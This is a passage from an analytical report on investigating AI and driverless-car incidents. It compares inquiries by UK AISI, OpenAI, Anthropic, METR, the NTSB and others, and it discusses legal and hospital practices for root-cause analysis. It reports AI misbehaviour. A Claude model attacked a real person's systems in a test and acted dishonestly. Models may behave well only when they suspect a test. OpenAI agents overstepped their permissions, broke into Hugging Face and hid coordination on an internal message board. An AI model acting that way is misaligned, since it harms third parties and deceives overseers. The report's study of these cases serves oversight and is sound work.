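The Institute investigated its own failure, so in one respect this inquiry was less independent than the one at OpenAI. The Institute sells no product and had no release to protect, but its job is to test dangerous models safely, so admitting that it ran a test badly could seriously damage its reputation. It still named its own outdated judgement as a factor, a kind of cause that investigators often leave out.

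In October the Institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario. The model might have attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise, so the Institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful. The result counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it didn't realize it would do harm.

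The investigators at OpenAI could not run such an experiment because they could not run the main model. The experiment still has limits, however. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. Because the Institute doesn't train Claude, it could test explanations for the behaviour from outside but could not trace the behaviour to a particular part of the training.

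Anthropic published a separate assessment in the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could have blamed the way UK AISI set up the test, and UK AISI could have blamed the model. Two accounts from organizations with opposite reasons to shift the blame are useful because each can reveal what the other leaves out. Both organizations acknowledged a failure on their own side. In contrast, when an outage followed a change by Amazon's coding agent, Amazon was both the agent's maker and its user, so no second organization had the records to dispute its account.

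One incident can't establish that the Institute was frank because it had nothing to sell. Hong Kong's public hospitals also have nothing to sell, and some of their inquiries were very weak. The Institute also had a simpler failure to explain and a model it could still run.

Developers share some responsibility for the conditions of outside tests. OpenAI has reported incidents in cyber evaluations that other organizations ran on its models. In response, it said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. If a developer approved conditions that proved dangerous, a thorough inquiry would have to cover that approval as well as the tester's mistakes.

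### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their role would include reporting incidents and helping assess the company's training processes, which OpenAI's terms had excluded. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported on October 16 that Anthropic was granting METR's researchers this access.

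METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, one on October 20 covering misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on November 5 covering the risks of automating AI research. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, so the new access may have made little difference to these two. By late November, METR's list of updates included neither an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents nor the review METR had planned for the UK Institute. The work may just be unfinished, since METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The list is also incomplete, as it omits the August report on Hugging Face.

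*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, because those supervisors have government authority and METR does not.

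The objection about authority is the strongest of the three. METR can hire more staff, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its social ties have not stopped it from publishing unwelcome technical results, including new vulnerabilities that one of its staff found in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March. A finding that a release date or a senior manager's decision had led to an incident would be much harder for a company to accept, and Anthropic could respond by ending METR's access.

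## Investigators with legal powers: driverless cars and the new AI laws

A carmaker can't end a federal crash investigation the way Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents and can demand evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety and can order recalls. Both have investigated driverless cars, so a reader can sometimes compare a company's account of an AI failure with a federal agency's.

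### From a distracted operator to a safety culture

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel was there to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged only the operator, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also gives her inattention as the probable cause. But the NTSB's investigators went on to look for underlying causes, and most of those they found involved Uber.

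| Question | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Why did the operator not brake? | She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. People are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. |
| Why did the car not slow down for Herzberg? | The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown. Each time, it ignored where she had been before. It also didn't expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. |
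| Why did it not brake once a crash was imminent? | Uber had made it wait one second in case of a false alarm, and then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. |
| Why was there no other safeguard? | Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and, about five months earlier, had stopped sending a second operator in each car. |
| Why did nobody stop operators from using their phones? | The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. |
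| Why had Uber accepted these risks? | Its self-driving unit had no safety plan and lacked staff with a background in safety management. |

Uber had technical reasons for some of these choices. Its radar might have interfered with Volvo's, and a test car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is also dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will produce false alarms, but objected that Uber had removed safeguards without equivalent replacements. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

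The NTSB's investigation took 20 months, and Uber resumed testing on public roads after nine. By then Uber had reviewed its own procedures, created a safety department and brought back the second operator. Even if Uber had done none of this, resuming tests would not have ended the investigation, because the NTSB was running it.

Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, finds it surprising that the NTSB made the operator's lapse the probable cause and ranked Uber's failings as contributing factors, even though it agreed that people can't reliably monitor automation. That criticism of the headline finding is fair, but the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's decisions, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The recommendations follow Sumwalt's view, since all six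 went to organizations: Uber, NHTSA, the state of Arizona and an association of state vehicle agencies.

None of the report's 19 findings mentions competition, costs or deadlines. The investigators link the removal of the second operator to a new tablet that made note-taking easier, and leave open whether Uber also wanted to save on wages or test more cars at once. They may have found no evidence of these motives, or they may have stopped at causes for which they could recommend a remedy, like the Swedish investigators whom Lundberg and his colleagues interviewed. The NTSB can recommend that a company adopt a safety management system, but it can hardly recommend that the company worry less about competitors. An investigator with legal powers and no product to sell can still stop before examining the business goals behind a decision.

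### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors (GM), had its worst accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told officials. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, employees set up an online "war room" that night to work out what had happened and what to do next. They soon focused almost entirely on news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. Cruise was trying to expand in the city at the time, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Just after midnight, the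 communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that the car had then moved on with her underneath.

More than 100 Cruise employees had received that information before the company met regulators later that day, including some of those who gave the briefings. The briefers played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention the dragging. They had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and officials who hadn't noticed the dragging couldn't ask about it. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not mentioned the dragging.

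Quinn Emanuel had better access than METR's investigators at OpenAI. It collected more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, and could ask for anything it wanted. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the car and found that it had incorrectly identified the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her and its own position, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop (Carrier Management, 2024).

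Both inquiries look competent, but Cruise had divided the subject between them. Quinn Emanuel's terms excluded the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes, and Exponent's job was to find the technical cause. Although the investigators had full access, neither job clearly included the question of whether management had expanded the service before the cars could recognize a person trapped underneath. The NTSB's single report on Uber had covered software, staffing and management. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's.

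Cruise's attempt to save its business also left the lawyers unable to interview two witnesses. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company laid off 24% of its employees in mid-December. Quinn Emanuel learned only afterwards of two remote operators who had watched the accident. One had told a colleague in October that you could "see and hear the bumps". One of them declined an interview and the other never replied. Quinn Emanuel did not think the missing interviews affected its conclusions.

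But commercial interest also pushed Cruise to investigate. The Department of Motor Vehicles wanted a root cause analysis and proof that Cruise had tested its changes before it would consider giving the permits back. Welch (2024) reports in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM hoped its admission of poor leadership would help get the cars back on the road. Cruise needed a diagnosis to recover its business, whereas a company can usually put a chatbot back online as soon as it seems to work.

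The penalties came later and were small, about $2.1 million in total. In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA over crash reports that left out the dragging, and a $500,000 criminal fine. In an agreement with the Justice Department that suspended the prosecution, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is considerably worse than what Quinn Emanuel had concluded ten months earlier. The admission doesn't strictly contradict the law firm's conclusion, since the firm was describing only the evidence it had reviewed by January, and companies sometimes make admissions to avoid a trial. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines. It never fully recovered, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

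### A repair that may not have worked

In October 2025, NHTSA began examining reports that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, were driving past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix by mid-November, and it announced a formal recall in December.

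In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after a software fix. The agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

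The word "most" may make the fix look worse than it was. If NHTSA knew of 10 incidents in the three months before the fix and 15 in the twelve months after it (these figures are invented), 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 3.3 to 1.25. If Waymo also had more cars on the road by then, the rate per car would have fallen further. NHTSA hasn't concluded that the fix failed, but the cars kept doing what the recall was supposed to stop, which suggests that Waymo fixed one cause and missed another.

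This kind of follow-up is largely missing from the AI cases where a company investigated itself. NHTSA could count the repeats a year later partly because school districts had recorded violations.

### How the investigating bodies work

The NTSB's rules address several reasons companies have for keeping an inquiry shallow. The board can issue subpoenas, so it doesn't depend on a company inviting it in. It does not assign fault, and its investigations have no opposing sides. US law also bars its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. In the cost model, this only partly lowers the cost of looking for causes, because lawyers can still use the underlying facts. But the NTSB can't enforce changes and can only recommend them, including to other agencies. In the Uber case, it criticized NHTSA and Arizona for weak oversight.

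England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body gives witnesses stronger protection. Since October 2023 it has had legal powers to enter premises and to demand documents and answers. It may not disclose what people tell it, even to their employers, unless an exception applies or the High Court orders disclosure. Like legal privilege, this lets people speak frankly, but the investigators must publish their findings. A patient's family may still resent not seeing the statements. In 2025 a government review recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Staff might then wonder whether their confidential interviews were really separate from inspections, even if the law kept its protections.

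The NTSB also needs help from the companies it investigates. It lets organizations with relevant technical knowledge join an investigation as "parties", which help gather facts but don't write the analysis. In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department. Uber supplied the data from the car and a playback of what its sensors had recorded, which outsiders would have struggled to reconstruct.

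In *Safety in the Skies* (1999), the research organization RAND warned that the parties best placed to help an investigation are often the ones that victims will sue. These parties have an interest in steering the investigators, and by taking part they learn things that may help them in court. Victims' families do not get to take part in this way. The Tempe investigation shows both the risk and a way to limit it. Volvo's simulations suggested that its own braking system, which Uber had disabled, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. This result suited Volvo, but the NTSB also cited supporting tests by two outside organizations, Euro NCAP and Thatcham Research. The board also found fault with two of the three parties. It can remove a party too, as it did in 2018 when Tesla published its own claims about a fatal crash during the investigation, although Tesla said it had chosen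 to leave.

An AI investigator would depend on the company even more. Volvo and the testing organizations could run a standard Volvo on a test track, but only OpenAI can retrain an OpenAI model without a suspect part of its training data. The investigator would need the power to order such an experiment, or at least to watch the company run it.

The closest American precedent for software was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. Its members came from government and the security industry, and it had no subpoena power. In 2024 it published a report on how Chinese hackers got into the Microsoft email accounts of senior US officials. The board blamed avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. The company had published a probable explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key, and later realized that it had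 no evidence for part of that explanation. It corrected the public account only after the board repeatedly asked about it. An investigator without subpoena power can therefore get a company to correct its account by persistent questioning, at least when the investigator acts for a government that is also a major customer.

The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. The board existed because of an executive order, so ending its work did not require an act of Congress. Congress made the NTSB independent by law in 1974, so an administration would find that agency much harder to abolish.

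### A duty to report is not a duty to explain

AI laws now require companies to report some incidents, but few require them to find out why an incident happened.

| Rule | Who it covers | Deadline for reporting | Duty to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, including a risk assessment and corrective action |
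| EU code of practice | Signatories that make the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None stated |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | None stated |

Article 73 addresses the conflict between restoring a system and finding out why it failed. A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It doesn't need their permission, so it can notify them and change the system on the same day. The rule covers alterations made as part of an investigation, and companies may argue that an emergency repair isn't part of one. A company could avoid most of the conflict by keeping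 a complete copy of the faulty version.

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, so it would probably never cover an online shop's chatbot that invents a refund rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems until no later than December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the meantime, Article 73 would have very little to apply to.

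The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that its third draft called for root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to do one or what information to use. Under the final version, which is somewhat more specific, a company should describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed. These are mostly technical causes, so a company could describe them all accurately without mentioning that a manager launched the product without testing it.

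California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. An incident report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. Large developers must also publish their procedures for responding to serious incidents, but they largely decide what those procedures contain. The law defines incidents narrowly, focusing on deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so OpenAI's flattering model and Anthropic's careless coding tool would almost certainly not have qualified. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

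Short deadlines help warn people quickly but leave too little time for diagnosis. Anthropic needed weeks to separate three overlapping bugs, and a company that had to name a cause within 72 hours would mostly be guessing. NHTSA asked Cruise for reports after one day, ten days and 30 days, which gives a company the chance to correct its first account. A similar schedule for AI would work only if an official compared the reports and asked about anything omitted from the later ones.

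The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check. Auditors check whether a company has adequate controls and follows them, while investigators explain why a particular failure got past those controls. An audit could still help a later investigation by showing what managers knew.

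The advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organizations told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They want mandatory, independent audits. California has gone some way towards this with two new laws, though neither is mainly about explaining incidents. LaCasse (2026) describes both in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Under one, the state will designate independent organizations to assess the risks of frontier models. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029.

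### For and against a federal investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, the two experts who questioned the independence of the OpenAI inquiry, want a federal body modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarizes their plan. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in specialists such as METR. To protect companies, it would investigate only when an incident met clearly defined triggers, and it would look only at that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company would not face several inquiries into the same failure.

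The best argument for a public investigator is that it could choose its own questions. METR could not do this at OpenAI, and neither could Quinn Emanuel at Cruise. A public investigator could also compare failures at rival companies, which rarely show each other their internal records, and examine the regulators, as the NTSB did in Arizona.

One of the plan's concessions, limiting investigators strictly to the incident, could let a company argue that earlier, similar events were out of bounds. At OpenAI, such events were among the most important things METR couldn't examine. The law would have to explicitly allow investigators to look at earlier warnings, as crash investigators routinely do.

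Opponents can reasonably ask whether the government could do the work. The NTSB can draw on decades of knowledge about brakes and metal fatigue, but even the companies that train AI models often can't tell which part of the training produced a particular behaviour. Most of the people best able to find out work for those companies, at salaries an agency would struggle to match. Investigators would also hold logs and perhaps copies of dangerous models, which would make the agency a target for spies. An agency is still possible, but these problems favour a small one that works on a few serious cases.

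The length of an investigation is a weaker objection, because findings about management stay useful after an AI model has been replaced. A 20-month investigation would probably end after the maker had replaced the model, but most of what the NTSB criticized at Uber, such as its failure to check cameras or replace safeguards, had little to do with the software version. The agency could also publish preliminary facts within weeks.

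Congress could also investigate by itself. LaCasse reports that before the November elections, House Democrats were preparing for a possible select committee on AI with subpoena power. A committee can start quickly and question executives in public. But its members have reasons to look for someone to blame, and witnesses will bring their lawyers if they expect this.

AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in the Senate in July, that aims to improve the tracking and processing of AI incidents. Better tracking would help researchers count failures but wouldn't explain them. In November a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed a review board for both cyber and AI incidents, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). If Congress creates the board by law, an administration could not end it as easily as it ended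 the last one. The board would still need subpoena power to investigate a company that refused to cooperate.

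## Practices inside a company that keep diagnosis separate from recovery

Most AI incidents will never reach a federal board, so the depth of an investigation usually depends on the company's own rules. Hospitals, IT departments and software firms have developed several practices to keep an investigation going after a repair. These practices are supported mostly by expert advice and experience from outside AI.

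The events before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face show why keeping diagnosis separate from recovery might matter. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), by July 4 heavy activity by agents had crashed Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the company's test environments. The security team closed one of the holes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the rebuilt service was online early on July 6, and agents were back on the internet within 47 hours. The people leading the repair didn't know that agents had been using Artifactory as a message board, although another team had seen signs of it in late May.

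### Keeping the evidence and the case open

Before a rollback, engineers can copy the faulty version, its prompt and settings, and the relevant logs. Hospitals do something similar with equipment. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a guide by a panel of experts, lists setting aside the equipment involved among the first steps after an accident, along with caring for the patient. (RCA2, or "RCA squared", stands for root cause analysis and action.)

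Investigators who still have the evidence can test causes other than the one they fixed, so they have less reason to name only what was easy to repair. Anthropic found the third cause of Claude Code's decline by removing lines from a system prompt it still had. By contrast, rebuilding Artifactory cleared the agents' message board. Surviving records let OpenAI date the first message to May 12, but the board was gone before the response leaders understood what it meant.

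Storing a prompt costs almost nothing, but storing users' conversations raises privacy problems, and a dangerous model must be kept in strict isolation. A saved model may also not be enough to diagnose a failure. Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 were in the systems that ran Claude, so the same model might have worked well elsewhere.

The ITIL practices for IT services keep separate records for incidents, which are disruptions to service, and problems, which are their underlying causes. When a service metric recovers, only the incident record is closed. InvGate's *Problem management* explains that finding causes is far slower than restoring service, and ITSM.tools' *Incident vs Problem Management* recommends giving the two jobs to separate staff.

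Much of this advice comes from companies that sell software for keeping such records. A second record can also easily be neglected. Atlassian's *Problem management roles and responsibilities* warns that problems without a clear owner sit in a backlog. Emory University's *Problem Process Guidelines* describes a database of known errors and workarounds. The database helps staff restore service, but a reliable workaround can make the underlying problem seem less urgent.

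At OpenAI, a separate owner would also have needed the power to keep the tests off, because a diagnosis that takes weeks can't prevent a repeat after two days. Waiting would have delayed OpenAI's research, but no customers depended on those tests.

### Who asks the questions

Investigators can write down their questions before an incident happens. RCA2 includes a standard set of "triggering questions" meant to broaden a review. An AI company's list might cover what training rewarded, which tests ran before release, who approved the launch and what targets the team had to meet. Writing the list in advance makes it harder to leave these topics out, because nobody can shape it to avoid an embarrassing answer and a skipped question is easy to spot. The evidence for this is indirect, since Lundberg and his colleagues studied investigators' manuals rather than their investigations.

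Such a list takes an hour or two to write, but early questions can be the wrong ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later recognized that its models had been solving hard tasks in ways their developers did not intend. Questions written on July 5 would probably have been about servers. So investigators should be free to add questions, but should have to give a reason for dropping one.

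It also matters who investigates and who they report to. In most of the teams that The Pragmatic Engineer surveyed, the people involved in an incident analyse it themselves, and many companies want this done within 36 to 48 hours. RCA2 instead recommends a team of four to six people who took no part in the event, including an expert on the process and somebody unfamiliar with it. It allows a manager to join only if the event happened in someone else's area and none of the manager's own staff are on the team.

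The National Patient Safety Foundation gives several reasons for keeping people who were involved in an event off the team that reviews it. They may steer the review away from their own part in the event, or feel guilty and demand excessive remedies, and colleagues find it hard to ask them difficult questions. The team interviews them instead. Managers of the affected department can comment, but they don't make the final decision. A team set up this way can more easily name causes that are expensive or awkward for the product's owner.

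This takes more staff time. If five people each gave a quarter of their time for six weeks, the review would use seven and a half person-weeks. Independence inside a company is also limited, because everyone answers to the same chief executive, who can abolish the investigating team. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document. The company described this as streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. An investigating team could be dissolved in the same way, though OpenAI's decision doesn't show that anyone wanted weaker investigations.

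### From findings to remedies

Many of the Swedish investigators whom Lundberg and his colleagues interviewed stopped looking once they reached a cause that somebody had a practical way to fix. To avoid this, investigators can finish their findings before anyone discusses remedies. Some software teams hold separate meetings for findings and remedies, at least a day apart. In The Pragmatic Engineer's opinion, this leads to much better remedies.

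RCA2 tells investigators to propose the most effective remedies they can think of, without censoring themselves. The chief executive or another top manager then approves or rejects each one. A manager who rejects a remedy has to record the reason, and the team looks for a substitute. A cause that is expensive to fix therefore stays in the findings even if managers decide not to fix it, and readers can see when a remedy doesn't fully address the stated cause.

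The main drawback is legal, since some of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed feared this kind of list. Investigators may also learn which proposals always fail and stop making them.

RCA2 also rates remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Under its guidelines, each review should produce at least one remedy rated "stronger" or "intermediate." A sensible equivalent for a chatbot is to rate remedies by how little they depend on the model following an instruction.

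| Strength | Hospital example | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that only fits the correct connector | Software that passes refund questions to staff unless it finds the rule on the policy page |
| Intermediate | A computer alert about drugs that interact | An alert to staff when an answer promises a refund |
| Weaker | Training, a warning label or a new policy | Another line in the prompt |

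The rating makes it harder to list a deep cause and then respond with only a reminder. The hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied relied mostly on weak remedies, and some of its accidents kept recurring. The National Patient Safety Foundation bases the scale on engineering principles that safety-critical industries have used for more than 50 years. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* makes the same distinction for American hospitals, but it cites RCA2, so it isn't independent support.

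Software companies could easily game RCA2's scale for rating fixes as it stands. The scale puts software changes in the intermediate group, so a prompt edit would qualify as intermediate. It also rates a second person's check of the work as weak, though such checks may work better for computer code than for drug doses. Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem promises trial periods and gradual releases for risky changes, which look fairly strong. New guidance in an instruction file for its coding tool is closer to a memo, which RCA2 rates as weak.

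### Checking later and telling the board

RCA2 gives each remedy a deadline, a measure and one named owner, not a committee. Some measures show whether staff carried out the remedy, and others show whether it worked. For a new hand gel system, a hospital might watch 100 encounters between staff and patients in a week, expecting 95% compliance, and also look for a 20% fall in infections spread by staff. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the team's last meeting, and audits to confirm that adherence lasts 12 to 18 months.

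Later checks can expose a stopgap that nobody replaced or a remedy aimed at the wrong cause. NHTSA did this from outside the company when it counted the school bus incidents that followed Waymo's software fix. An AI company can easily turn the original failure into a permanent test for every new version, but results from real use are harder to interpret. If a chatbot invents a rule in one out of every 1,000 refund chats and the remedy changes nothing, there is still a 61% chance that the next 500 chats will contain no invented rule. The company would need about 3,000 chats without an invented rule before luck became an unlikely explanation, since an ineffective remedy would still have a 5% chance of producing a run that long.

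Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, has stopped tracking corrective actions from its reviews. Its engineers found that they would have done most of them anyway, and preferred to discuss what had surprised them. But Honeycomb had only about 35 engineers, who were largely free to choose their own work. At a larger company, an untracked task could easily be put off to work on the next release.

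RCA2 also recommends that the board review the results of significant investigations. Directors can question launch decisions and business targets that an employee might not dare to challenge. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review of the Hugging Face incident. But directors depend on managers for much of their information, and may worry about revenue themselves. On July 29, OpenAI agreed to terms with METR that excluded training and safeguards from the outside inquiry, although OpenAI's own inquiry covered them.

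### Blameless postmortems

To encourage the same candour as software companies' blameless postmortems, RCA2 bars hospitals from using a review's findings to discipline staff. Each hospital has to define in advance which acts are blameworthy and handle those outside the review. RCA2 also does not accept human error as a root cause, because another well-meaning person could make the same mistake.

A blameless review doesn't ensure that anyone examines managers' decisions. Chris Evans of incident.io, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, describes "blameless buck-passing", in which teams under pressure from above politely shift the implied blame to another team. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) complains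 that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, readers can't tell why a warning seemed unimportant at the time. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response, so a fuller explanation may follow.

A postmortem can describe a decision without condemning whoever made it. John Allspaw suggests asking how an action made sense to the person at the time, a question that applies to executives as well as engineers. For example, a report could explain that the head of sales saw the holidays approaching and didn't know nobody had tested refund questions. In a small company everyone will know who this is, so the promise not to punish people has to cover managers too.

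### The case against separation

The people who fixed a fault often know the most about it. Anthropic's caching bug involved three systems and had passed several reviews, so a separate team would have had to learn a lot before it could help. Investigators can interview the engineers, as RCA2 recommends, but that takes time from people who may still be repairing the product. If the first repair was incomplete, users wait longer for the next one.

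A detached team may also lack influence. RCA2 calls for assigning each remedy to someone with the authority and resources to carry it out. In a software company that will often be the product's owner, who may not believe the findings of an inquiry they had no part in.

Separate teams can also lose information. At OpenAI, what one team saw in May didn't reach the leaders of the July repair, and the company now plans to centralize its incident response. A separate investigating team could have created another gap. Emory University's guidelines partly address this problem by keeping the two processes separate but typically using the same tools for both. The authority to set the scope and close the case probably needs to be separate, but the records and many of the people can overlap.

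A company also can't investigate everything this thoroughly. An RCA2 review should take no more than 30 to 45 days, which is still far too long for every wrong answer from a chatbot. Hospitals following RCA2 score each event by severity and likelihood, and give the riskiest a full review. Near misses are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they precede, so hospitals can review similar ones together every three or six months. An AI company could group minor errors in the same way.

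### The refund chatbot again

The shop's false refund rule had five explanations: the prompt was missing a line, there was no hand-over to staff, managers had a target for chats that end without a human, no evaluation included a refund question, and the launch was rushed. Each practice would help with different explanations.

| Practice | What it would probably reach |
|---|---|
| Keeping the faulty version | The missing line and the missing hand-over, because engineers could see what else the old chatbot invents |
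| A separate diagnosis task | The missing hand-over and probably the missing evaluation |
| Questions written in advance | All five, if the list covers tests, approvals and targets |
| Investigators outside the product team | The managers' target and the hurried launch |
| Findings before recommendations | The target and the launch, even if managers refuse to change them |
| Rating remedies by strength | The missing hand-over, because a prompt line alone would be too weak |
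| A check some months later | The missing hand-over, if the chatbot has invented another rule |
| A report to the board | The target and the launch |

The list of questions covers the most for the effort it takes, but an engineer who reports to the head of sales might leave the question about the launch blank. A small shop is unlikely to have a board committee or spare investigators. It could save the prompt and the conversation, open a second ticket, and have its owner go through the questions with everyone involved. That might take a day, which suits a dispute over a pair of headphones better than a six-week inquiry would.

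### What AI companies say they do

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) gives investigations a small role, saying that risk assessments may draw on investigations of serious incidents "if applicable". The company became more specific after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

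OpenAI promises in its technical report to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will set out when staff must escalate a concern, which teams take part, and who can pause activity or approve restoring it. OpenAI expects safety, security and research staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A rule about who approves restoration could have helped on July 5, but the published plan doesn't make approval depend on a completed diagnosis.

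OpenAI's own inquiry continued well after recovery and extended to how the model was trained. The company found that one training run had rewarded the model for probing systems it wasn't supposed to use, and that this behaviour increased. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. The planned remedies include rewards that discourage such behaviour and stronger isolation, which would rate well on the hospital scale. The plan lists no change to the unsolved tasks, though OpenAI had blocked new runs of the hacking test by July 20.

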